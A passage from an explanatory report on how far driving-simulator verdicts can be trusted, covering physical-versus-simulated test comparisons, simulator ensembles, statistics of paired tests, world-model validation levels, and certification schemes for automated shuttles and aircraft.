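| Marginal pass 3 | 5.9 m | 3 | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 |
| Clear pass 1 | 5.5 m | 3 | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 |
| Clear pass 2 | 6.0 m | 2 | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 |

In the physical tests, 62.5 per cent of the runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3 per cent of the runs based on simulated passes were safe. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the eight runs based on simulated failures repeat only two cases. Both of those cases failed at least once in the physical tests, as did one of the five simulated passes.

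The pass that failed in the physical test had the second-largest distance in simulation, larger than that of a "clear" pass. The team had called it marginal because similar cases failed. In this small sample, the results of similar cases were a better warning than a case's own distance, which is a reason to check them before trusting a simulated pass.

Some of the disagreement came from staging the test. The platform that pulled the dummy could not start automatically when the car reached a given distance or after a set delay, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the platform by hand. Fremont and colleagues also list errors in the car's starting position, differences in how the car or dummy moved, less detailed laser data in the simulator, and Apollo running on different computers.

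To separate staging errors from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues used the dummy's measured movements to simulate four of the track runs again, five times each. They compared the car's paths by their worst deviation, counting 1 m or 1 second as 1. The simulated paths differed from the real one by 5 to 11, but from one another by only 1 to 4. So neither the dummy's timing nor Apollo's variation between runs explains the whole gap. The simulated car turned more sharply, for example, possibly because the simulator did not properly represent a slight uphill slope. They concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough by itself to guarantee anything about the real car.

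Replaying the track recordings also suggested why the car had behaved dangerously. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first. So most of these failures arose in planning, where a more realistic camera image would probably have made little difference.

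Eight people took half a day to prepare the track, and about 25 runs took the other half. The amount of work involved helps explain why such experiments are small. The figures describe driving software from January 2019, so they are not a reliable guide to how well current simulators perform.

### Cheaper crashes with small cars

Researchers can observe many more physical failures with small cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car, and a simulated copy of it. Three published lane-keeping networks drove both cars around an 11 m track at up to 5 km/h. The team trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones.

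In ordinary driving, the distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars, but the distributions of lane position differed. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Real images are noisier, and a real car takes time to respond to a command, a delay the simulator left out. An engineer who had checked only the network's outputs would have concluded that the simulation matched.

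The team then ran 642 single laps with altered camera images, half in simulation and half on the real track. In 570 of them, software added one of 19 kinds of disturbance, such as blur, artificial fog or a change in brightness, at one of five strengths. Failures were about as common in simulation (197 of 285 laps) as on the track (206 of 285). But the car left the track and could not return in 191 physical laps, compared with 152 simulated ones.

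Adding up results before comparing them can also make simulated and physical totals look similar, because opposite errors offset one another. With changes to brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the network DAVE-2 drove 7 of 15 laps without a failure in simulation and only 1 on the track, so at least six of the simulated passes gave false confidence. With added noise, it drove 5 of 20 laps without a failure in simulation and 7 on the track, so at least two simulated failures were false alarms.

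In the remaining 72 laps, the team added a pattern designed to force the car left or right. It caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps and 22 of 36 physical ones. The Chauffeur network failed 8 of its 12 simulated laps and none of its physical ones, so all eight were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the attack.

The simulator underestimated the effect of many disturbances and overestimated the effect of attacks, so no single correction would fix both errors. But some of the difference between simulated and physical results may come from training, because each environment had its own trained networks. The physical car also never drove through real fog, since software added the fog to its camera images. And a small car on an indoor track cannot show how well simulation predicts the behaviour of a full-sized one.

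### Comparing simulators with one another

If physical tests are too expensive, engineers can run the same case in a second simulator and trust the results on which the two agree, but the two often disagree. In Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a lane-keeping network drove a 70 m road with three bends in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and the Donkey Car simulator. Nobody tested the network on a physical version of the road, so the two-to-one majority does not show which result was right.

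Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tried to use such disagreements. Their method, called digital siblings, runs the same roads in BeamNG and Udacity and groups them by number of bends and sharpness. For each group, it multiplies the two failure rates:

combined failure rate = rate in BeamNG × rate in Udacity.

If half the roads in a group fail in one simulator and four-fifths fail in the other, the combined rate is 0.4. If none fail in one simulator, the combined rate is zero, whatever happened in the other.

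The team tested three networks, each in two versions, and checked the predictions against the Donkey Car simulator. In four of the six comparisons, the two combined simulators predicted failures better than either did alone. In the other two, BeamNG alone did better, but engineers without a reference would not know which simulator to choose, so combining them reduces the risk of relying on the worse one.

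However, the reference was itself a simulation. Biagiola and colleagues justify using it with evidence that the simulated and physical Donkey Cars steer alike. The earlier tests by Stocco and colleagues also found that the two cars' positions in the lane differed, and a car's position determines whether it leaves the road.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates also removes false alarms but increases false confidence. Suppose only one simulator reproduces lens glare, and the shuttle fails to stop for a backlit pedestrian in that simulator but stops normally in the other. The combined failure rate is zero, so the method discards the result from the only simulator that reproduces the glare. This may be acceptable for deciding which failures to repeat first on a track, but an assessor should not treat the discarded failures as passes.

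Sorokin and colleagues' program, MultiSim, runs each road in two simulators and looks for roads that score badly in both, with little difference between the scores. The team counted a failure as valid if it recurred in all five repeat runs in a third simulator. On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 per cent for digital siblings and 47 per cent for searches in a single simulator. Part of MultiSim's advantage over single-simulator searches arises because failures from those searches had to recur in both of the other simulators, which is harder than recurring in one.

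"Valid" here means only that the failure does not depend on one simulator. The failure may still depend on something that all three simulators leave out. Suppose each of two simulators wrongly passes one in five of the cases that fail physically. Both pass only one in 25 of these cases if their errors are independent, but one in five if they make the same errors, for example because both leave out glare. Their perfect agreement then makes the result look more reliable than it is.

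Engineers cannot easily tell how much two simulators have in common. In the digital-siblings experiment, BeamNG's failure rates correlated better with the Donkey Car simulator's than Udacity's did in five of six comparisons, even though Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator both use the Unity game engine. Only physical tests can show whether two simulators misrepresent the real world in the same way.

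### Why 235 studies do not give a rate

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed research published since 2018 on the reality gap in driving tests. They selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. In 76 per cent of the selected studies, researchers try to reduce the gap, and in 94 per cent they report some way of measuring it or of checking that a method works.

The 94 per cent is a share of publications, not the rate at which simulated and physical results agreed. A study counts if it compared simulated laser scans with real ones, asked people how realistic a picture looked, or measured whether a detector improved. These measures can be useful, but none shows how often a car that passes in simulation also passes on a track. Only eight studies report pass or fail rates, or how often the automated system had to hand over control. Another 22 report collision rates, but these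 can be equal in simulation and reality even when different cases ended in a crash.

The map also shows that researchers rarely examine more than one link between a simulator error and a verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted most of the measurements into four families: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use more than one family, and three use all four. Even those 61 may not have traced an error from one stage to the next, because a team can report better images and fewer crashes without testing whether the better images caused the drop in crashes.

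Averaging the studies' results would not solve the problem, because researchers choose their own simulators, vehicles and cases, often picking difficult cases on purpose, and unsuccessful methods are less likely to be published. Lambertenghi and colleagues instead call for collections of paired simulated and physical runs, with false confidence and false alarms reported separately.

### Reading a table of paired tests

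Here is such a table for the shuttle, with invented results. The engineers draw 10 cases at random from the simulated failures and 10 from the simulated passes, and run each once on the track.

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Passes in simulation | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Simulated and track results matched in 15 of the 20 cases, or 75 per cent. Four of the 10 simulated failures were false alarms, and one of the 10 simulated passes gave false confidence.

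Ten cases are too few to establish that the rate of false confidence is near 10 per cent. Let *p* be the true share of simulated passes that fail on the track. The chance of seeing no more than one failure in 10 independent cases is

(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9.

This falls to 0.05 when *p* is about 0.39, so the engineers can say only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 39 per cent of simulated passes would fail in physical tests. To lower the limit to 10 per cent, they would need to test 46 simulated passes physically and find no more than one failure.

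The 75 per cent agreement is even less informative, because it depends on testing equal numbers of simulated passes and failures. Suppose that in 1,000 random virtual runs, 20 fail and 980 pass, and that the rates in the table are exactly right. On the track, 12 of the 20 simulated failures would fail, and so would 98 of the 980 simulated passes. Simulated and physical results would match in 894 of the 1,000 cases, or 89 per cent, but the simulator would have predicted only 12 of the 110 physical failures. Predicting a pass every time, without any simulation, would be correct in 890 cases.

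This calculation works only because the engineers drew the 10 passes at random. If they had picked low-sun cases because they distrusted the simulator's camera model, the rate of false confidence would apply only to low-sun cases. The physical test plan contains both random cases and cases chosen to test a suspected weakness, so the engineers should keep a separate table for each group.

Even a perfect simulator's results would sometimes differ from physical ones. If a case near the limit fails in half of all physical runs, a simulator with the same failure rate will still give a different result from a single track run half the time. In the 2020 experiment, one of the two simulated failures was unsafe in two of its four track runs. For such cases, it makes more sense to repeat the test in both environments and compare the failure rates.

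The cause of the one false pass may be more useful to know than the rate. If the recordings show that glare delayed detection, the engineers should stop relying on simulated passes in low sun, however good the other results are. If the shuttle had only a small margin in simulation, they could instead require a larger one. Suppose they raise the minimum score for a simulated pass to +1 m, and this turns three of the 10 simulated passes, including the false one, into failures. The remaining seven all passed on the track too, but six of the 13 simulated failures are now false alarms.

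The stricter rule looks much safer, but with no failures in only seven cases, the rate of false confidence could still be as high as 35 per cent, which is hardly better than before. The engineers also chose the new limit after seeing these results, so they need new paired tests to find out whether it works.

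## When may a simulator's verdict count as evidence?

A simulator can be good enough for one decision and not for another, so a credibility assessor judges it against the particular decision it will support. If the shuttle's engineers use it only to choose cases for the track, a wrong result wastes a morning, but if they accept a simulated pass in place of a track run, the same error can leave a dangerous fault in the shuttle.

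### One decision, step by step

Here is an assessment for the shuttle, with invented details:

1. State the decision. The company wants simulated passes to replace some track runs of the parked-van scenario, on dry roads with the sun at least 20° above the horizon.
2. Identify the quantities that matter to it. These are the distances at which the pedestrian comes into view and the detector reports her, the delay before braking, and the braking force.
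3. Verify the code.
4. Compare the simulator with independent physical measurements.
5. Estimate the remaining uncertainty.
6. State the limits of valid use.
7. Control the versions.

Engineers verify the code by checking that the program solves its own equations correctly, which they can do without a vehicle. A shuttle that brakes from 25 km/h at 4 m/s² should stop in 6.0 m. If the simulator updates the speed only every 0.1 seconds and treats it as constant in between, it calculates 6.4 m. Halving the interval should roughly halve the error, and if it doesn't, the program has another fault.

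The comparison with the real shuttle shows whether those were the right equations. It needs measurements that were not used to build the simulator. If the engineers adjusted the brake model until it matched Monday's tests, they need new tests to check it.

Suppose that in 30 random paired runs the simulated shuttle stops on average 0.2 m further from the pedestrian than the real one, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 m. If the differences follow a bell curve and these figures are exact, the real gap is smaller than the simulated one by no more than 0.2 + 1.64 × 0.4 ≈ 0.9 m in 95 per cent of runs. Because 30 runs give only estimates of the two figures, the engineers replace 1.64 with 2.22 to have 95 per cent confidence in the limit, which raises it to about 1.1 m. They would then accept a simulated pass only if its score is at least +1.1 m. This margin covers ordinary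 variation but offers little protection against a detector that occasionally misses the pedestrian altogether, because the differences would then not follow a bell curve.

A simulator's verdict can count as evidence only for the conditions in which the simulator was compared with physical tests. These might be speeds of 10 to 25 km/h on dry asphalt with the sun between 20 and 60°. Some combinations of conditions within those ranges may still be untested.

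The assessment also applies only to the versions the engineers compared. If they retrain the detector, they must compare its detection distances again, but they don't need to repeat the braking comparison.

### The United Nations criteria and PRISSMA

The United Nations' first regulation for approving fully driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, requires manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the draft also applied this idea to track and road tests. This is sensible because a dummy that starts moving late in a track test can mislead an assessor as easily as a poor camera model in a simulator.

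The rules build on earlier work by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, including UNECE's *Guidelines and recommendations for Automated Driving System safety requirements* (2024). The UN approach covers the whole virtual toolchain, which means all the models, data and programs that turn a scenario into a result. Assessors consider five properties:

- capability: what the toolchain can simulate, and the risks of relying on it
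- accuracy: how closely it reproduces measured data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the ODD and the assessment in question

An assessor can therefore object to a good simulator if the people running it don't understand its limits. The principles apply to driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, has an annex on assessing the credibility of a virtual toolchain.

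Under the draft global rules, regulators would judge whether a simulation is suitable and could require demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But the minutes collected with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service. An applicant should therefore expect to propose and defend its own limit for simulator error.

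The French project PRISSMA provides more detail on how to measure such errors. In *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues treat the test system itself as needing verification. They examine its models of sensors, vehicle dynamics, communications, traffic and weather one by one. For cameras, they compare real and simulated pictures of the same calibration charts to calculate the errors in lens distortion and in darkening towards the image edges. For satellite positioning, they compare the distribution of simulated errors with that of errors from a real receiver, both with and without signals that reach it by several paths.

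PRISSMA's general plan for experiments starts by describing the real service. Next, the team runs the real system on a controlled test site, then in a digital twin, a virtual copy of that site. This order gives the team physical results to compare with the virtual ones.

An assessor would do well to check each model separately and also test the whole toolchain. Separate checks expose errors that cancel each other out when the models run together, but they can miss errors that arise from connecting the models. For example, the camera and brake models may each be accurate while the program that links them adds a delay that only a test of the whole toolchain would reveal.

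### Realism and fitness for a use

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish fidelity, accuracy in selected properties, from realism, a broader resemblance to the real world. For a stated use, a simulator needs fidelity in the properties that affect the decision, and the rest can be crude. For example, a test of whether the shuttle slows down wherever a van could hide a pedestrian requires the correct street layout and shuttle speed, but plain grey boxes can stand in for the vans.

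Realism does not make up for an error in the simulated brakes or timing. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical verdicts agree.

### Simulators that learn the world from data

Some newer simulators, called world models, are themselves neural networks. They learn from recordings to predict what happens next, given the current scene and the vehicle's action. They can generate video of a street without anyone programming the houses, the light or the other drivers. Their physics isn't programmed either, so there is no braking equation to verify.

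*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions for accepting verdicts as evidence when they come from world models that generate new scenes as video. The conditions don't cover simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene, because engineers can partly check those against the recording.

The main concern with a learned world model is the actions in its training data. Most recordings come from vehicles driven competently, often by people, and a competent driver rarely heads for a pedestrian without braking. A faulty shuttle might, and the world model would then have few examples from which to predict the result. It might generate a pedestrian who steps back or fades from the picture, and the shuttle would pass the test because of the simulation's error.

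The proposal has five levels, and a simulator must satisfy each one before moving to the next:

| Level | Evidence required | Status of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Not admissible |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes | Not admissible |
| L2 | Reactions match real measurements within declared conditions and for a declared length of time; the simulator detects and refuses inputs outside them | Valid within those limits |
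| L3 | Developers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the tested system | Still valid only within the limits, but failures outside them are visible |
| L4 | Simulated and real outcomes correlate within the limits | Counts as assurance evidence |

Oefinger and colleagues call this proposed standard "prescriptive rather than empirical" and do not claim to have validated a simulator with it. Whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order is still an open question.

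A test of the lowest levels used two driving world models, Vista and Epona, with 400 short clips and eight kinds of commanded manoeuvre. Vista's video was closer to real footage on two standard measures of visual quality, but it carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33 per cent of clips, compared with 54 per cent for Epona and 12.5 per cent by chance. This is a clear counterexample to choosing a simulator by how realistic it looks. However, two models are too few to show how often realistic video fails to follow commands correctly, and the two did not produce their clips through the same software.

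The team also measured how long each model could follow a commanded path with an average error of no more than 1.8 m, half the width of an American lane. Vista stayed within this limit for 1.6 seconds and Epona for 3.2. The shuttle takes 2.2 seconds to stop after the detector reports a pedestrian, so Vista would exceed the limit before the shuttle had stopped. Epona would not, but an error of 1.8 m is larger than the shuttle's entire 1.5 m margin. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, which the parked-van scenario mainly tests. These measurements compared the generated path with the command, so they do not show that the motion was physically correct. Oefinger and colleagues did not test the rest of L2, or L3 and L4.

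Correlation, the requirement at L4, is also not enough on its own, because an assessor needs to know the size of the simulator's error as well. Suppose a simulated shuttle always stops 2 m further from the pedestrian than the real one. The correlation would be perfect, but no simulated run would fail, because even a real collision would appear in the simulator as a stop 2 m short of the pedestrian.

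### Correcting a small physical sample

If engineers can measure a simulator's bias on a few physical runs, they can remove that bias and still benefit from the correlation between simulated and physical results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, an established statistical technique that uses a second, related quantity to make an estimate more precise.

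The engineers run *n* cases both physically and in simulation, and another *k* cases in simulation only. *F* stands for the physical results, *G* for the simulated results of the same cases, and *G*′ for the additional simulated results. The estimate of the average physical result is

estimate = mean(*F*) − *β* × (mean(*G*) − mean(*G*′)),

where *β* is a weight calculated from how *F* and *G* vary together.

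Suppose the shuttle stops 4.0 m short of the dummy on average in 20 random track runs. In simulation, the same 20 cases average 5.0 m, while 1,000 further random cases average 4.5 m. The 20 track cases were evidently a little easier than usual. With *β* = 0.9, the engineers correct the track average to 4.0 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.55 m. The simulator overestimates the stopping gap by 1 m, but this doesn't affect the correction because a constant error appears in both simulated averages and cancels.

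With the best choice of *β*, the variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) × (1 − *k*/(*k* + *n*) × *ρ*²) × Var(*F*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between *F* and *G*. Without simulation, it would be Var(*F*)/*n*. When *k* is much larger than *n*, the fraction *k*/(*k* + *n*) is close to 1, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the variance. This is a reduction of up to 64 per cent. For the shuttle's 20 track runs and 1,000 simulations, the reduction is 63 per cent, and the estimate is as precise as one from 54 track runs. With only 20 additional simulations, it would be 32 per cent. The confidence interval shrinks less than the variance, by 40 per cent at most in this example, because its width depends on the square root.

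Luo and colleagues combined 138 pairs of real and simulated driving episodes at junctions with 781 further simulations. Adding the simulations cut the variance of their estimate of the average closest distance to another vehicle by 83 per cent. They calculate that matching this without simulation would have taken 807 real episodes. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9, probably in part because the simulator reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. It may be much lower for a simulator that has to invent the scene.

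In their test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following a commanded velocity was only 0.07, so 400 additional simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by just 0.3 per cent. The team then used 50 of its 200 paired runs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. On the remaining 150 runs the correlation rose to 0.62, but because fewer runs were left for the estimate, the variance was only about 6 per cent below the original.

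The method also requires every case to be drawn at random from the conditions of interest. In the shuttle's physical test plan, the 20 random cases qualify, but the 40 that engineers chose for other reasons do not.

The formula's most serious weakness for certification is its handling of rare failures. Let *F* be 1 if the shuttle fails on the track and 0 if it passes, and suppose all 50 paired track runs are passes. Because *F* never varies, its measured covariance with the simulated results is zero, and so is *β*. The formula then gives an estimated failure rate of zero, with zero variance, however many failures the simulator finds. Yet a shuttle that fails in 1 per cent of runs has a 60 per cent chance of passing all 50. The formula for clean runs supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 5.8 per cent.

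Engineers could fix *β* in advance from older data, but even with a high correlation on ordinary crossings, this doesn't help with a failure the simulator cannot reproduce, such as one caused by lens glare. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate only averages, and leave rare extremes to future work. Occasional collisions are possible even when the average gap is 3.55 m.

### Relying on a simulator where nobody can check it

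The same problem affects credibility assessment in general. Engineers validate a simulator in scenarios that are easy to test physically, then want to rely on it in scenarios that are dangerous to test, such as a child running into the road at full speed. The agreement they measured between simulated and physical results in the easy scenarios may not extend to the dangerous ones.

A simulator error too small to detect in a low-speed test can matter at higher speeds. Suppose, as before, that the simulated brakes slow the shuttle by 4 m/s² and the real ones by only 3.5 m/s². In a test from 10 km/h, the real shuttle needs 0.14 m more to stop. This is less than the measurement error of 0.3 m, so the engineers conclude that the brake model is accurate. From 25 km/h, the same fault adds about 0.9 m, more than half of the shuttle's margin.

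The engineers can partly check the simulator's verdict on a dangerous case by splitting the case into parts that are safe to test. They can brake at full speed on an empty track, and they can park the shuttle facing a low sun while a real person walks out from behind a van at various distances. This leaves only the combination untested, including effects such as vibration and motion blur. They can also raise the speed in steps and record the simulator's prediction before each one. If the error grows from step to step, they know not to trust the next prediction.

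Recordings of ordinary traffic contain some situations that nobody would stage. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) proposes a way to search for them. Developers write a formal description of a failure found in simulation, and a program searches labelled recordings from real vehicles for matching scenes. The developers then run their system on the real sensor data to see whether the failure recurs. Engineers could use the same search to check simulated passes, by finding scenes with pedestrians in low sun and measuring when the detector reports them. But a recorded scene does not change when the shuttle brakes, and the rarest scenes may be missing from the recordings. Records of real failures would be even more useful, but Oefinger and colleagues note that they are scarce.

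Where none of this is possible, a simulated failure outside the validated conditions is still a reason to investigate, but a simulated pass there should not count towards approval. If the company cannot obtain measurements for low sun on wet roads, it can leave that combination out of the ODD until it has them.

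## Which review steps lead to a certificate?

By the end of testing, the shuttle company has thousands of results, most of them from simulation, and wants to keep many of the details secret. The assessor cannot repeat every test, so the review needs a way to decide which results to believe and what the shuttle may do on the basis of them. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) give a detailed proposal in *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*. They designed it for deciding whether to permit testing on public roads and suggest that it could later help to shape type approval.

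In this procedure the authority also sets the safety requirements. The assessor has to be independent of both the applicant and the authority, because both may want a favourable report. For example, the authority may have publicly promised a driverless bus by spring.

### Agreeing on the tests

The review has six steps:

1. The applicant describes the tests that the vehicle should pass in its ODD.
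2. The assessor looks for gaps in the list. If an important test is missing, the applicant has to revise the list.
3. The applicant runs the tests, virtually or physically, and reports a rating for each.
4. The assessor repeats some of them on the real vehicle.
5. The assessor compares the ratings and advises the authority.
6. The authority approves the vehicle, refuses it or approves it with conditions.

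The applicant writes the list of tests because it knows the vehicle best and because the assessor could not work out every relevant test for each applicant. The assessor only outlines the range of situations the tests should cover and checks the list against it. A missing test can also point to a flaw in the vehicle. If the shuttle's developers have no test in which a pedestrian turns back halfway across the road, they may not have designed the shuttle to handle that situation.

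Each test has a measure and three limits, which divide the results into four ratings. For the parked van, the measure is the gap at which the shuttle stops, and the limits might be 1.5, 2.5 and 4 m. A gap below 1.5 m is a fail, from 1.5 m to just under 2.5 m is acceptable, from 2.5 m to just under 4 m is fair, and 4 m or more is good. The company reports only the rating, so it does not have to reveal when its detector detected the pedestrian or how its software controlled the braking.

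The assessor runs a test if the applicant gave no result for it, if the result looks inconsistent, or as a spot check. An applicant may lack the equipment for a few tests, but if too many results are missing, the vehicle fails.

### A daylight approval for the shuttle

Suppose the company wants to run the shuttle in the evening as well as in daylight. These are six of its tests, with invented results:

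| Test | Applicant's rating | Assessor's rating | Reason for repeating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van, high sun, dry road | Good | Good | Spot check | Pass |
| Parked van, high sun, wet road | Fair | Acceptable | Spot check | Pass with non-conformity |
| Parked van, overcast afternoon | Acceptable | – | – | Pass with non-conformity |
| Pedestrian bends down in front of the stopped shuttle | None | Fair | No result | Pass |
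| Parked van, dusk | Good | Fail | Inconsistent | Fail |
| Parked van, night, street lamps | Fail | – | – | Fail |

The company had no dummy that could bend down, so it left that test to the assessor. The dusk rating looked suspicious because it was better than the rating for an overcast afternoon, when the camera has more light. On the track, the shuttle stopped too close to the dummy. The assessor did not repeat the night test because the applicant's own test had resulted in a fail, and no new result could have changed that to a pass.

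After a failed test, the assessor advises either against approval or for approval with conditions. De Gelder and Op den Camp describe a vehicle that fails only in low light and may therefore operate from sunrise to sunset. The shuttle also failed only in low light, so the assessor can recommend the same limit.

A rule that permits service from sunrise to sunset would include the low sun that blinds the camera and caused the shuttle's earlier failures. If the shuttle passes only with the sun at least 15° above the horizon, the correct limit would remove almost an hour and a half of service from each end of the day at a latitude of 45° around the equinox. A timetable also can't account for a dark thunderstorm at noon, so the shuttle needs a light sensor that stops it when it is too dark.

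### What happens to weak passes

The assessor records a non-conformity when the vehicle passes a test but shows a weakness that the applicant should address. This always happens when the rating is "acceptable" or when the assessor's rating is lower than the applicant's, as on the wet road. The assessor can also record an observation, for instance if the shuttle hesitated oddly but endangered nobody. Neither a non-conformity nor an observation prevents approval by itself, but requirements tend to become stricter, and an applicant who ignores a non-conformity may fail the next assessment.

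Many weak passes together are a reason for concern. If each of 34 such tests had a 5 per cent chance of failing when the assessor repeated it, there would be an 83 per cent chance of at least one failure. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore suggest a demerit-point system. A vehicle starts with, say, 100 points and loses one to three for each non-conformity, depending on its severity. A vehicle that reaches zero fails, even if it has passed every test.

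The numbers are only an illustration, and a fixed total would work badly. A vehicle can't lose all its points with fewer than 34 non-conformities, so it could never fail a short assessment on points. In an assessment of 1,000 tests, a vehicle could lose all its points because one in ten results was a narrow pass. Adding more tests would make an applicant more likely to fail, even though the vehicle was no worse. Points should therefore depend on the share of weak results, and hundreds of good ratings should not offset a serious weakness.

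The procedure also includes little guidance on what a wrong rating implies for the others. In the paper's hypothetical example, the assessor repeats 6 of 14 tests and gets a worse result in 3. Two of these results lead to non-conformities and the third to a failed test, while the applicant's ratings for the remaining eight tests stand. Since half of the checked ratings were too high, the assessor would have good reason to repeat those eight as well.

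Chance can explain a single disagreement, particularly near a limit. If the shuttle usually stops about 2.5 m from the dummy, two honest testers may well rate it differently. The rule usefully encourages caution, because applicants can protect themselves by reporting their worst result and lose nothing if the assessor's is better.

### Rules for road vehicles

The nearest equivalent in international law is the United Nations' draft Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists its scope as passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light vehicles. The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for the regulation in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) sent the countries concerned a legal notice on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would take effect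 on the day of adoption, around the end of January 2027, though a country can accept it but decline to apply it from that date. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the June vote.

According to Connected Automated Driving, the draft global rules would require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, a safety case, evidence that its test methods are credible, and monitoring in service, in addition to test results. The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for controlling risk from development until after the vehicle is on the road, and auditors examine it. UN News reports that the rules also require a data recorder, and that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

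The assessor then runs confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to explain how to choose them. The choice depends on the driving function, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may use virtual tests within the toolchain's capability. De Gelder and Op den Camp excluded virtual tests by the assessor because they expected applicants to refuse to hand over a model of the vehicle.

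Two features of the UN rules make the quality of the first review particularly important. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a weak review in one country can put poorly tested vehicles on the roads of several. In minutes published with UNECE's draft, the British representative explained that a paragraph on authorities' competencies applies only to the authority that grants an approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom also pointed out in October 2026 that some requirements have no matching assessment provisions. Assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same vehicle while all following the rules.

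The shuttle's legal category may also change. UN expert groups concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for the type approval of fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, performance requirements and tests are not enough for such complex systems. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and document that the vehicle's automated system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users throughout its life. If the authority only witnesses a physical test, the applicant may prepare the vehicle, the track and the dummy, so the witness should choose the test values on the day.

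De Gelder and Op den Camp note that in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles, one organisation often acts as both applicant and assessor. They suggest that it could separate the two roles internally. Having testers and developers report to different directors is better than no separation, but both directors still have an interest in the company selling cars.

The American position could change through a counterpart to Regulation No. 185, written for countries that belong to a separate 1998 agreement. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for comments on the draft in January 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the agreement expects each country to begin bringing all or part of the text into its national rules, or to give written notice if it decides it cannot.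 The UN vote alone therefore created no duty for American carmakers. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management and testing. The comment period runs until July 2027 and may be extended.

### Rules for aircraft

In aviation, the authority approves the design itself, and the difficulty is agreeing on what counts as adequate evidence for a learned component. The joint standard ARP6983/ED-324, still a draft in 2025, could provide a common answer for Europe and the United States. Once it is published, an authority would still have to recognise it, and each applicant would then have to show that its own system complies before the product could be approved under it.

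Without a recognised standard, the applicant and the authority have to agree on the evidence for each project. The US Federal Aviation Administration can write special conditions when existing rules do not cover a new design feature. EASA expects robustness tests, and its initial limits on criticality favour systems that advise the pilot over networks that land the aircraft.

The road and aviation arrangements differ most in who tests and who decides:

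| Scheme | Status | Main documents from the applicant | Independent examination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gelder and Op den Camp | Research proposal | Test descriptions and ratings | Selected physical tests | Authority |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Pending until about the end of January 2027 | Safety case, safety management system, test evidence | Audits and confirmatory tests | National approval authority |
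| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Adopted in 2022 | Safety documentation, safety management system | Some physical tests, which the authority runs or witnesses | National approval authority |
| US road rules | Self-certification in force | No application for approval | None required before sale | Manufacturer; NHTSA can order a recall |
| Aircraft with learned components | Certification rules in force; ARP6983/ED-324 a draft in 2025 | Hazard analysis and evidence agreed with the authority | The authority's review | EASA or Federal Aviation Administration |

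### Who should run the tests?

An applicant can run far more tests than an assessor because the applicant owns the simulator, knows how to operate the vehicle and can test every night during development. If an assessor had to build its own simulator for each vehicle, a small shuttle company might not be able to afford a review, and the assessor's simulator might represent the vehicle badly. The applicant can reasonably do most of the testing, provided that the assessor can catch wrong results.

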